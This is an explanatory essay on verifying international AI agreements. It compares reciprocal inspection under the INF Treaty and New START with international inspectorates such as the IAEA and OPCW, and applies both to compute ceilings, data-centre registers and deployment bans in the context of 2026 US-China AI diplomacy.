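# Reciprocal Inspection or an International Inspectorate: Who Should Verify AI Agreements

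## What an AI agreement would need checked, and who could check it

Verification means gathering and judging evidence on whether a party is keeping an agreement. It became a standard part of arms control during the Cold War, and an agreement to limit artificial intelligence (AI) would need it for much the same reason. A government that slows its AI programme while a rival secretly continues weakens itself and may not make anyone safer. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, warns that states may refuse any limits if they cannot trust others to observe the same ones.

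Arms control has two main models for who does the checking. In reciprocal verification, the parties inspect each other with their own officials, and each draws its own conclusion. The United States and Russia did this under the INF Treaty, which banned a class of missiles, and under New START, which capped long-range nuclear weapons. In the other model, a standing international inspectorate sends its own staff to inspect states and reports to its members. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does this for nuclear material, using accounting, cameras, seals and inspections, which it calls safeguards. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) does it for chemical weapons.

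As of early December 2026, no known AI agreement between states had verification provisions. The case for either reciprocal inspection or an international inspectorate therefore rests on the arms control record, on theory, and on technical studies of what an inspector could learn about a computer system. Much of the argument is about the sovereignty a state gives up by accepting verification, which can mean control over access, secrets, or the judgement of its own conduct. The two models also differ in whether other states believe the findings, in the technical skill they can draw on, and in how well they work with more than two parties.

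### Declaring, monitoring, judging, responding

Checking an agreement involves four tasks. A party makes a declaration of the sites, equipment or activities that the agreement covers. Inspectors monitor the party by collecting evidence through visits, instruments or satellites. Someone then makes a compliance judgement, deciding whether the party has broken the agreement. Finally, other states respond, with anything from a private complaint to sanctions or withdrawal. Strictly speaking, verification is only the monitoring and the judging. But inspectors have no baseline without a declaration, and a violator has little reason to care what they find unless other states might respond.

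Suppose a state declares that a data centre holds 20,000 AI chips, and inspectors count 26,000. Counting the chips is monitoring. Someone must then judge whether the extra 6,000 are a clerical error, a delivery that the next declaration would have covered, or an attempt at concealment, and the evidence from the visit may not be enough to decide.

The two models differ mainly in who monitors and who judges. Under both, the state with the data centre declares it, and governments impose the penalties, since an inspectorate has no army or customs service. Under reciprocal verification, American and Chinese officials would count chips in each other's countries, and each government would reach its own verdict, with nobody above them to settle a disagreement. Under an inspectorate, the same staff would inspect both countries and report to every member. However, the staff might only report facts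 and leave the formal finding of a breach to a board of member governments, which would bring politics back into the judging.

A party can also refuse access, so Baker and colleagues point out that a procedure may never catch the violation itself. Their remedy, which has a precedent in nuclear non-proliferation, is to presume that an uncooperative party has something to hide, or to make the refusal itself a breach.

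An on-site inspection involves a host, the state whose site is inspected, and an inspecting side, the state or body that inspects it. A routine inspection is a visit to a declared site under an agreed quota or schedule. It can confirm that a building holds what the declaration lists, but it cannot find a building that the declaration omits. To find undeclared buildings, an agreement needs challenge inspections, which a party demands at short notice because it suspects a violation. These are harder on the host, which has less time to protect secrets unrelated to the agreement.

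States also monitor each other without entering anyone's territory, using satellites, sensors and signals interception, which diplomats call national technical means. States that have these means will go on using them whoever runs the inspections, but they will probably provide only some of the evidence needed to verify an AI agreement. Baker and colleagues count intelligence work, including human sources and cyber operations, among six approaches that could each give meaningful evidence of compliance, but they class satellite images as a weaker supplement.

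### Training, deployment, compute and data centres

To train an AI model, a developer starts with a network of billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, feeds it text, images and computer code, and runs an algorithm that gradually changes the numbers to improve the network's predictions. Later stages of training teach the model to follow instructions and carry out tasks. The largest training runs occupy thousands of specialised chips for months, but the finished model is a set of files that fits on a few storage drives, so an inspector is much more likely to notice a large training run than to find the model it produced.

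Deployment means running the model, either for the public or inside the developer's own organisation. Internal deployment is easy to overlook, since a company can use a model for its own research for months before any outsider sees it. Publishing the weights raises a different problem. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, note that users can download models with published weights and modify them without the developer's knowledge, and that almost all Chinese models are open in this way. A rule on deployment would probably have to treat publication as deployment, because nobody can recall the files afterwards.

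Compute is the amount of computation used to train or run a system. Engineers usually count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. A common rule of thumb for the main stage of training a language model is six operations per parameter per token, where a token is a word or a piece of one. A model with 200 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens therefore needs about 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Compute can also be estimated from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips by their rated speed, the share of that speed they achieve in practice, and the time they run. Ten thousand chips rated at 10¹⁵ operations a second, working at 40 per cent of that rate for ninety days, perform roughly 3 × 10²⁵ operations. An inspector who doubts what a developer says about a model can therefore count chips and days to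 work out the most computation the site could have done. However, a developer trying to evade a limit can reach the same total with half the chips by running them for twice as long.

Data centres house the chips, along with their power supply and cooling. Chips that train a model together have to exchange data constantly, so developers pack them close to one another, and a site with tens of thousands of them is hard to hide from a satellite. But from outside, a hall of processors training a new model looks much like one answering customers' questions. Baker and colleagues limit their study to what they call large-scale use, meaning thousands of AI chips over multiple months, so that checks need not extend to universities and small firms.

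### Three rules as test cases

Three simple rules illustrate what each model of verification would have to handle. The United States and China have not announced talks on any of the three.

A ceiling on training compute would prohibit each party from training a model with more than an agreed amount, say 10²⁶ FLOP. Each party would declare its large training runs, and the checker would have to confirm that those runs were no larger than declared and that there were no other large runs.

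A register of large data centres would require each party to list every site above a certain size, with its location, owner, and number and type of chips. Of the three, this is the closest to counting missiles. It would still need a rule for sites in one country that serve tenants from another, which are already contentious. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that the US Commerce Department moved on 16 November 2026 to restrict China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese entities can rent computing power.

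A ban on deploying models that fail agreed safety tests would restrict models by what they can do, regardless of size. In an example from Baker and colleagues, developers would have to test future frontier models, the most capable of their time, for how much they ease access to weapons of mass destruction. If the results pointed to an unmanageable risk, the developer would have to delay large-scale deployment until further tests showed that it had dealt with the risk.

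Some rules are harder to check than others. Baker and colleagues divide the work into declared and undeclared uses of compute. For declared uses, a checker must establish that models and their outputs were produced as the developer claims, and that they have the properties the rule demands, such as a passing test score. For undeclared uses, the checker must account for everything that known data centres do and rule out hidden ones, including large scattered collections of chips. Checking a register mostly requires ruling out hidden data centres and confirming the chip count at the listed sites. Checking a compute ceiling also requires accounting for what the chips did. Checking the deployment ban requires all of this and verifying the test results. The ceiling and the ban both depend on something like the register, because a checker can't account for the use of an unlisted data centre.

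The checks also differ in how much the result depends on who does the judging. Two competent inspectors with the same access should count about the same number of chips, whichever government pays them. They are more likely to disagree about whether a model has failed a safety test, because they can dispute how hard the testers tried to draw out a dangerous ability and where the pass mark lies. Disputes over who should judge compliance are therefore likely to be sharpest over safety tests. Another problem applies to both reciprocal inspection and an international inspectorate. Baker and colleagues caution that proving a training run stayed below some number of operations, or that a score fell below some threshold, does not show that the rule reduces the danger it was meant to reduce.

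### Where diplomacy stands

The closest thing to a negotiation on AI limits is the exchange between the United States and China. An earlier meeting, in Geneva in May 2024, went badly. According to MacCarthy and Schonander, the Americans sent technical experts, the Chinese sent political and foreign policy officials, and the discussion drifted into trade. They date the revival of the exchange to April 2026, when the American developer Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos had found previously unknown software vulnerabilities and that it would not release the model publicly. Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May, and on 19 May China's foreign ministry confirmed that they had agreed on an intergovernmental dialogue on AI.

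The dialogue took its present form during Xi's state visit to Washington in September. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com Staff, 2026) reproduces the AI passages from both governments' texts, which are almost identical. In each, the governments announce a dialogue to exchange views on risks and benefits, schedule the next exchange for November ("by November" in the American text), and provide for a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents. The American version uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for the technology, where the Chinese version uses "AI". Neither passage mentions declarations, inspections or any other kind of checking.

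The incident channel is the most concrete item, but even its scope is undecided. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear which incidents would count or what each side would tell the other. Paul Triolo, a technology policy analyst who spoke to the US broadcaster VOA, said that both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, and then agree on a threshold for passing the news on. Such a channel would cover a small part of the first task, declaring, and none of the other three, because each government would know only what the other had chosen to tell it.

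On 10 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who had worked on the channel in talks before the September summit, described what he expected next. In prepared remarks quoted in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he mentioned exchanging best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before release, and a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents. The exchange of testing practices has some bearing on a deployment ban, which could not work without tests that both sides accept. But comparing test methods falls well short of letting the other side see the results, let alone run the tests.

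Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, alongside a summit of Asia-Pacific economies. They agreed to draw up an action plan for the overall relationship, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), and Xi called for coordination to keep AI under human control, according to Reuters' *China’s Xi says US should do ‘right thing’ on Taiwan* (2026). The next day Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. VOA reported that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. Trump and Xi did, however, issue a joint written declaration in Shenzhen with President Vladimir Putin of Russia that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", according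 to News' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026).

None of the 2026 arrangements includes verification. The military understanding would be hard to verify even if both governments wanted to, because no public text defines a major military action or what counts as human involvement. Public accounts also don't make clear whether the round of the dialogue promised for November took place as a separate meeting.

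MacCarthy and Schonander want the talks to remain an exchange of technical practice and not to aim at a binding treaty or even shared norms. They borrow from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment the idea of "parallel" action, in which each country adopts safeguards because it thinks them wise, not in return for anything. Their precedent is the 2024 statement by Xi and President Joe Biden that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, a policy that neither side had made conditional on the other's. Unconditional restraint of this kind needs no inspection. A compute ceiling is different, because few governments would hold their best developers below a fixed level of capability regardless of what a rival did. Once one side's restraint depends on the other's, somebody has to check. Chris McGuire, a former US official whom MacCarthy and Schonander criticise, wants agreements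 that place some constraints on both countries' AI. But VOA reported that even he told a panel the September results might be close to the most the relationship could bear.

The two governments have only hinted at who should do the checking. Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, quotes Trump as saying after Shenzhen that both countries wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes". Trump has also said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation", which is hard to reconcile with an international inspectorate inside American data centres, though Chinese officials might be no more welcome there. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, quoted in Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*, called for the United Nations to have a central role in AI governance, which falls short of an offer to admit inspectors. Such positions can shift quickly after a shock. Baker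 and colleagues cite the Cuban Missile Crisis and the attacks of 11 September 2001, which both led to deep and fairly rapid cooperation, in the first case between bitter rivals.

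## States inspecting each other: the INF Treaty and New START

The United States and the Soviet Union cooperated after the Cuban Missile Crisis, but Moscow did not agree to intrusive on-site inspection, even in principle, until the Reykjavik summit of October 1986. American negotiators had kept proposing on-site inspection for more than two decades. There was little precedent for it. *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty* (Harahan, 1993), the official American history, describes an agreement among 35 states that let teams of four officers observe large military exercises, but led to only five inspections in 1987. The INF Treaty, which Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed in December 1987, gave the two countries the right to more than 340 inspections in its first full year.

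The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty obliged both countries to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres within three years, and never to build more. A complete ban is easier to check than a limit on numbers, because after the deadline any such missile is a violation and nobody has to count them.

### The INF Treaty, from declaration to factory gate

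The State Department's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (INF Treaty)* reproduces the treaty's lists of every missile, launcher and base that each side held on 1 November 1987, with the coordinates of the bases. Each side updated its figures when the treaty took effect on 1 June 1988, and every six months after that. Between updates, the two sides notified each other through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, offices in Washington and Moscow that stay in contact around the clock. A party had to give thirty days' notice before it began destroying missiles and report a missile's transit within 48 hours of its completion. Missiles had to be either at listed sites or in transit between them, and transit could last at most 25 days. A satellite photograph of a missile anywhere else would therefore have been evidence of a violation.

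Inspectors then checked the lists in what were called baseline inspections. During July and August 1988, each side could send teams of up to ten people to count what was at the other's declared sites, except the factories. The Soviet Union and its allies had 130 inspectable sites, and the United States had 31, most of them in Western Europe. A Soviet official, quoted in the American history that the Federation of American Scientists keeps online, said American teams made 108 inspections in the first six weeks, while Soviet teams checked 26 of the 31 American sites.

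Elimination inspections came next. Teams of up to twenty watched the other side burn, blow up, cut apart or launch its missiles. The treaty required these visits, so neither party could save money by relying on the other's word. When a base closed, the other side had 60 days to visit and confirm that nothing remained. By May 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles, 846 American and 1,846 Soviet, according to the US government's International Information Programs.

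To deter either side from secretly rebuilding its force, the treaty also gave each a quota of short-notice visits: twenty a year for the first three years, fifteen a year for the next five, and ten a year for the last five, or 185 in all. Under the inspection protocol, in a copy kept by the Federation of American Scientists, the team landed at an agreed airport and only then named the site it wanted to see. The host had nine hours to get the team there. The visit could last 24 hours, with up to eight more if the escorts agreed. Inspectors could look inside a building, container or vehicle only if it was big enough to hold a banned missile. The escorts took any photographs, using the inspectors' instant cameras, and each side kept a print. At the end, the team leader and an escort signed a factual report, to which the host could add comments. These were routine inspections, limited to sites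 on the treaty's lists, including sites that had closed.

The most intrusive measure was continuous monitoring at the gates of two factories. One was the Votkinsk Machine Building Plant, in the Udmurt region of Russia, which had done the final assembly of the SS-20, the main Soviet missile that the treaty banned. The plant still assembled a permitted missile, and one stage of it looked from the outside like a stage of a banned one. Up to thirty American inspectors lived beside the plant and watched its exits day and night, because a banned missile might leave disguised as the permitted one.

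The Soviet side declared any shipment large and heavy enough to be a banned missile before it reached the gate. The Americans could weigh and measure every departing vehicle, and they let it go if it was too small or too light to carry one. If the plant said a large shipment was not a missile, it had to prove it. For permitted missiles, inspectors could use imaging equipment to see into the sealed canisters, and eight times a year they could have a canister opened and measure the missile inside.

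Soviet inspectors had the same right at Hercules Plant Number 1 in Magna, Utah, which had made rocket motors for the American Pershing II. The United States had no plant that posed the same risk as Votkinsk, so the treaty let the Soviet Union monitor a former production site instead. The National Academies' *A Status Report on INF Inspections* recounts that the American side had pressed hardest for factory monitoring.

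This took a large bureaucracy. Harahan reports early American estimates of up to 400 staff and an annual budget of more than $120 million. An undated summary from the US On-Site Inspection Agency, kept by the Federation of American Scientists, lists 452 American inspections and 270 visits by foreign teams to American sites, besides the permanent teams at the two factories.

### New START and the problem of counting

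New START set ceilings, so its inspectors had to count weapons that both sides were allowed to keep. Each country could have 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, 700 deployed long-range missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers in total. The treaty took effect on 5 February 2011, and most of its methods came from START I, a 1991 treaty on the same classes of weapon. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*, START I had assigned each launcher a fixed number of warheads, which gave an upper limit but not necessarily the true count. New START limited the actual number of deployed warheads and let inspectors check it.

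The two governments exchanged full databases of their forces twice a year and notified each other when something moved or changed status, for instance when a heavy bomber spent more than 24 hours abroad. They had exchanged over 2,300 notifications by the time of the State Department's *New START Treaty Implementation Update* (2012). Every missile and bomber also had a unique identifier, much like a serial number. An inspector could read the number on a missile and check whether it was listed at that base in the database, and a missile with an unlisted number would have been hard to explain.

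Each country could make up to eighteen inspections a year. Ten were "Type One" visits, to bases with deployed missiles, submarines or bombers, where inspectors could check warhead numbers. The other eight were "Type Two" visits, in which inspectors went to places holding only non-deployed equipment or checked that a country had converted or destroyed what it said it had. Both countries used all eighteen in 2011. In the second treaty year, the United States had made fourteen inspections by October and Russia twelve, according to the State Department's *New START Treaty Inspection Activities Treaty Year Two*.

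Practical disputes went to the Bilateral Consultative Commission, a committee of the two governments that was supposed to meet at least twice a year. The commission also settled the number of missile tests for which each side would share telemetry, the flight data a missile transmits. It had no chairman or outside member who could decide a question when the two governments disagreed.

### One inspection from notice to report

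Suppose the United States wants to inspect a Russian missile base. It gives at least 32 hours' notice that a team is coming, but does not say where the team will go. After landing, the team leader names the base. From then on, the Russians must keep the relevant missiles and launchers where they are while the escorts arrange the journey.

At the base, the Russian commander tells the team how many missiles are deployed there and how many warheads each one carries. The team then picks one missile. A Russian crew covers its warheads to hide their design but not their number, then exposes the missile's front section. If the commander has said that the missile carries four warheads, the inspectors should count four covered objects. If the Russians say that a fifth object is not nuclear, the Americans can test it with a radiation detector. The team writes up what it saw, both sides sign the report,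 and any question they could not settle on the spot can go to the commission. Officials in Washington then decide for themselves whether Russia is keeping the treaty.

Inspectors learn little about the rest of the force from one count, but the host does not know in advance which missile they will pick. If Russia had put extra warheads on one missile in ten, ten random counts would have had about a 65 per cent chance of finding at least one of them (1 − 0.9¹⁰), and twenty counts about 88 per cent. If it had overloaded only one in fifty, ten counts would have missed all of them about four times in five. Cheating on that small scale would not have brought Russia much military advantage, so the inspectors were most likely to catch the violations that mattered most. The real odds of detection were somewhat lower than these figures, since some Type One visits went to bomber bases.

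### How the inspections ended

INF inspections ended in 2001 because the treaty provided for only thirteen years of them, although the ban had no end date. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of violating the ban with a new ground-launched cruise missile, which it later identified as the 9M729. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2018) lists the details Washington had by then given Moscow, including the names of the companies that developed the missile, its test history and the coordinates of the tests. Russia denied that the missile could fly 500 kilometres. President Trump announced in October 2018 that he would withdraw from the treaty. Both countries suspended it the following February, and it lapsed on 2 August 2019, according to a Congressional Research Service update from that day.

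Even if inspections had continued, they might well have missed the 9M729. Short-notice visits went only to listed sites, and measuring a missile's dimensions does not show its range. The details that Washington gave Moscow seem more likely to have come from intelligence work than from inspections. The two governments had a committee for such disputes, the Special Verification Commission, but like its New START counterpart, it could only bring them together to talk.

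New START inspections stopped in 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic and never resumed. In August 2022 Russia refused an American inspection, objecting that its own inspectors lacked equal access to the United States. The dispute was partly over Western sanctions imposed after the invasion of Ukraine, which the State Department said did not prevent Russian inspectors from coming, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Conditions Talks on New START Inspections*. Russia then called off a November meeting of the treaty's consultative commission. In January 2023 the United States made its first formal accusation that Russia had breached New START, Axios reported in *U.S. accuses Russia of violating terms of nuclear arms control treaty* (2023).

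Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation the next month. He said that Russia could not admit American inspectors to its nuclear sites while the United States and its allies were seeking its defeat in Ukraine. Russia promised to stay within the numerical limits but stopped supplying the data and notifications the treaty required. The State Department (2025) still could not certify Russian compliance at the end of 2024. The treaty allowed only one extension, which the parties had already used, and it expired on 5 February 2026.

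### The argument from reciprocity

Neither treaty put anyone above the two governments who could make a host open its gates. The case that reciprocal verification can work anyway rests on three premises:

1. Each side exposes itself to inspection as much as the other does.
2. Each side can answer a refusal in kind, by closing its own sites.
3. Each side trusts the inspectors, because they are its own officials.

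If all three hold, a host has a selfish reason to keep admitting inspectors, and neither government has to rely on an outsider's word.

The INF Treaty exposed the Soviet Union more than the United States. The Soviet side had four times as many sites to open and more than twice as many missiles to destroy. At the factories, Americans watched a working missile plant, while Soviet inspectors watched one that had stopped making the banned missile. The imbalance continued under START I. Russian monitoring at a plant in Promontory, Utah, ended in April 2001, but American monitors stayed on at Votkinsk, according to the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency. The treaties did give both countries equal rights, with the same annual quotas and the same limits on team size. Equal rights were evidently enough for Moscow while it wanted the treaties, but by 2022 unequal access was its stated reason for refusing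 an inspection, whatever its real motive. An AI agreement would face the same problem early, since American and Chinese data centres differ in number, size and ownership, and an equal quota of visits could expose one country much more than the other.

Refusing inspections in retaliation works only on a government that wants to inspect. The threat will keep a state cooperating as long as it thinks it gains more from seeing the other side's sites than it loses by showing its own. In the early years of New START both countries used most or all of their inspections, which suggests that they valued them highly. By 2023 Russia, at least, probably no longer did. The State Department (2023) pointed out that Russia had not announced an inspection since 25 February 2020, although American sites had been open to it since June 2022. Putin's speech suggested that the war had also given Russia more to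 lose by opening its own sites.

The United States retaliated anyway in June 2023, withholding telemetry from its missile tests and revoking the visas of Russian inspectors. Neither measure brought the inspections back. Russia lost access that it had not been using, and each new countermeasure left both governments knowing less about the other's forces. The threat of retaliation may have deterred refusals before 2020, when both sides had more to lose, but this is hard to prove because the only evidence would be an absence of refusals.

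The premise about trusting one's own inspectors has held up best. The INF protocol required inspectors to be citizens of the country that sent them and to get that country's permission before disclosing what they had learned. A government could therefore train its own people, hear their doubts in private, and combine their reports with secret intelligence.

The host, however, has good reason to suspect the same people of spying. The INF protocol let escorts examine the visitors' equipment on arrival and impound anything unrelated to the inspection. Equipment left at the airport went into a store that neither side could open alone. The On-Site Inspection Agency had a deputy director for counterintelligence, selected by the head of the FBI. A state's trust in its own inspectors also does nothing to persuade the other side. Washington believed its own evidence on the 9M729, but Moscow rejected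 it, and no inspector accepted by both governments had examined the missile.

### Did verification fail, or did politics?

There is a good case that politics ended New START. The inspections ran normally until a pandemic interrupted them, and a war kept them from restarting. Even then, both sides seem to have kept to the limits. ABC News, in WHEE's *US-Russia nuclear arms treaty expires as Trump looks to include China*, reported that Washington never accused Russia of exceeding them. Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated the treaty for the United States, told ABC that American intelligence could detect such a breach without Russia's help. Putin had offered to observe the limits for another year, but the United States never formally replied. Trump wanted a new agreement that included China. According to Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026), Thomas DiNanno, the State Department official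 responsible for arms control, said that extending the treaty would not have helped the United States even if it had been legal, because a deal with only one nuclear power was "simply inappropriate in 2026". He was objecting to which countries the treaty covered, so even perfect inspections would not have answered him.

The opposite answer is that a verification system has failed if one party can shut it down when relations worsen, because that is when the other party most needs it. Russia ended the inspections, data exchanges and committee meetings by refusing to take part, and the treaty gave the United States no remedy except to do the same or withdraw. On this view, it also matters less that the limits seem to have held. Without data or visits, American officials had to estimate Russian warhead numbers by other means, and satellites cannot count the warheads under a missile's nose cone.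 The INF Treaty had a more obvious defect, since it provided for only thirteen years of inspections even though its ban on a class of missiles was permanent.

Both answers are partly right, because they concern different tasks. The monitoring worked well while it lasted. Inspectors counted the items the treaties covered and watched thousands of missiles being destroyed. The weakness was in judging compliance and responding to suspected violations, because no outside body could settle a disagreement between the two governments. An independent inspectorate might have helped judge compliance if Russia had agreed to let it examine the 9M729. It is less clear that it would have kept sites open to inspection in 2022, since international inspectors also need the host's consent.

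Relations between the United States and China, the most relevant to AI, have shown the same weakness at an earlier stage. The two countries held arms control consultations in November 2023, but China later suspended them over American arms sales to Taiwan, according to the European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* (2026). The same dispute could disrupt an AI agreement between them, however well its inspections worked.

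### What has replaced New START

Nothing has replaced New START's limits or its inspections. The day after it expired, the Kremlin said Russia and the United States both saw a need to start talks quickly (Los Angeles Times, *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed*, 2026). Talks still had not started in late September, when the Kremlin's spokesman said they should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*, 2026). In their Shenzhen declaration of 19 November, Trump, Xi and Putin promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but set no limits and announced no concrete measures. The next day Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said there was no reason to expect negotiations soon or to discuss their format. He also wanted any future framework to cover new technologies with military uses (RTVE,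 *Rusia abre la puerta a un diálogo sobre "los riesgos nucleares"*, 2026).

The United States and Russia still have an older agreement to notify each other of missile launches, and both still run their risk reduction centres. The European Council on Foreign Relations suggests that the two countries and China might one day voluntarily agree to keep within New START's old limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers, which China is unlikely to reach. But it warns that such an understanding could become unstable without formal verification.

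## Independent inspectorates: the IAEA and the OPCW

Russia could end New START's inspections by refusing to admit American inspectors. An international inspectorate answers to many governments, so no single one can recall the inspectors or shut the system down everywhere, though a host can still keep them out of its own territory. The IAEA, founded in 1957, and the OPCW, founded in 1997, are the main examples.

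### How nuclear safeguards work

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which took effect in 1970, recognises five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China. Every other party must sign a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which puts all the nuclear material in the country under IAEA checks.

The state begins by declaring its nuclear material and the design of each facility that holds it. Inspectors visit to confirm that the buildings match the drawings, since an extra pipe or hatch could be a way to remove material unseen. The operator then keeps accounts and takes stock at intervals, while inspectors check the figures with measurements of their own. The sum is simple:

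material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Fuel at a nuclear power station comes in numbered assemblies, so the difference between the recorded stock and the stock found should be exactly zero. At a plant that handles powders, liquids or gases, the staff have to measure the stock, and small measurement errors produce a difference even when nobody has taken anything.

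Inspectors therefore need to know how large a discrepancy matters. The IAEA uses the significant quantity, the approximate amount of material "for which the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded". For plutonium, it is 8 kg. For highly enriched uranium, which is at least 20 per cent uranium-235 (the isotope that sustains a chain reaction), it is 25 kg of uranium-235. For less enriched uranium, which needs more work before it is usable in a weapon, it is 75 kg of uranium-235. These amounts are larger than a bomb itself needs because they allow for losses in processing.

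Accounting has limits at a large plant. If a plant processes 5,000 kg of plutonium a year and measures it to within one per cent, the error could be 50 kg, or about six significant quantities. So the IAEA also installs cameras and puts tamper-evident seals on stores and equipment. An inspector who finds a seal intact, and no unexplained movement on the recordings, doesn't have to remeasure what is behind the seal.

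Some critics think the IAEA has set its thresholds much too high. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, has proposed cutting the figures for plutonium and highly enriched uranium by a factor of about eight, to roughly 1 kg and 3 kg, according to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA’s Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*. If the critics are right, a skilled state could divert enough for a bomb while staying under the amount that inspectors aim to detect. A ceiling on training compute would lead to a similar dispute, because better algorithms get more capability out of the same compute.

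Every year the IAEA's permanent staff, the Secretariat, draw a conclusion about each state. Much of their evidence comes from inspections, which they combine with other information. The IAEA (2025) reported more than 3,000 verification activities in the field during 2024, at over 1,300 facilities. The Secretariat presents its conclusions in June to the Board of Governors, which consists of 35 member governments.

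IAEA staff can report that they could not account for some material or that a state refused them access, but the agency's Board of Governors decides by vote whether the state has broken its agreement. The Board can ask for more evidence first, as it did before a 2025 report on Iran. If it finds a breach, it reports the state to the UN Security Council. It made such findings against Iraq in 1991, North Korea in 1993, Iran in 2005 and Syria in 2011.

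IAEA inspectors in North Korea found good evidence on their own that the country's declaration was wrong, but they could not find out what was missing from it. In 1992 they noticed that the declaration did not match their measurements, and they asked to see more sites. North Korea refused, and in 1993 it announced that it was leaving the NPT, although it suspended the withdrawal a day before it would have taken effect.

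### Iraq and the Additional Protocol

Iraq had a comprehensive safeguards agreement throughout the 1980s, and inspectors who visited its declared material found nothing seriously wrong. Meanwhile, Iraq was secretly trying to enrich uranium for a weapon, partly in other buildings at Tuwaitha, the nuclear complex the inspectors were visiting. The programme came to light only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991 and the Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers there.

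The inspectors had been checking whether Iraq's declaration was correct but had little means of checking whether it was complete. On paper, the IAEA could ask for a special inspection elsewhere in a country, but it needed a reason to suspect a particular place. Routine visits were unlikely to provide one because inspectors went to agreed points inside declared facilities.

In 1993 the IAEA began to look for ways to detect undeclared nuclear work. It could use some of them under its existing legal authority. For those that needed new authority, the Board approved a model text in 1997 called the Additional Protocol. A state that accepts it has to declare much more, including uranium mining, trade in specialised equipment, and nuclear research that involves no nuclear material. Analysts can then check for more kinds of inconsistency, such as a mismatch between a country's uranium production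 and the needs of its declared reactors.

The protocol also lets inspectors go to any building on a nuclear site, with as little as two hours' notice if they are already there for another visit. They can take environmental samples, such as swabs of dust from a wall, at other places in the country. Enrichment and reprocessing leave particles that are very hard to clean away, so a swab can reveal work that stopped years earlier.

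How much the IAEA can conclude about a state depends on which agreements the state has accepted. The Japan Atomic Energy Agency has published a breakdown for 2024. For 75 states with the protocol, the IAEA found no sign of undeclared activity and concluded that all nuclear material was in peaceful use. For another 61 with the protocol, it was still evaluating whether undeclared activity existed. For 31 states with a comprehensive agreement but no protocol, its conclusion covered only the material they had declared.

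The IAEA sometimes declines to draw a conclusion about a state. States with very little nuclear material can sign a small quantities protocol, which suspends most of the usual checks. In 2005 the IAEA's Board decided that the original version was a weakness and approved a stricter one. The IAEA no longer draws conclusions for states that keep the old text, of which there were 15 in the 2024 results.

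The Additional Protocol is voluntary, and according to the IAEA, 144 states had it in force at the end of June 2025. Syria had not accepted the protocol when it built an undeclared reactor, which Israel bombed in 2007. An AI agreement that left this kind of access to a later, optional protocol would probably have the same gap, and states would have less reason to sign the more they had to hide.

### The nuclear-weapon states

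The NPT does not require the five nuclear-weapon states to accept safeguards. The United States offered in 1967 to open some of its civilian plants to inspection anyway, because countries such as West Germany and Japan had complained that inspections would put their nuclear industries at a disadvantage. The other four later made their own offers.

Under a voluntary offer, the state lists the facilities it is willing to show, and the IAEA chooses which of them to inspect. The American offer excludes anything with direct significance for national security. Only ten facilities across all five states were selected in 2024, according to JAEA's breakdown. The IAEA concluded that the material it had checked there either was still in peaceful use or had been withdrawn from safeguards as the state's agreement allowed, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across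 190 states in 2024*. This conclusion was never meant to cover the states' weapons programmes.

The NPT asks most countries to renounce nuclear weapons that five of its members already have, and IAEA inspectors concentrate on the countries that renounced them. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to copy the IAEA for AI, because an AI agreement would first have to restrain the countries with the most advanced developers, above all the United States and China. In the nuclear case, both countries decide for themselves what inspectors may see. If either could withhold data centres on national security grounds, it could easily exempt the ones that mattered most, since the same chips serve commercial and military users. The IAEA's experience is still useful on technique, but it offers little evidence that a great power would accept compulsory inspection by an international body.

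### Chemical weapons and the same rules for everyone

The OPCW is a better precedent in this respect. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which it implements, bans chemical weapons for all 193 parties and has no privileged class like the five nuclear-weapon states. The United States, Russia and China are members and have the same duties to make declarations and admit inspectors as every other member.

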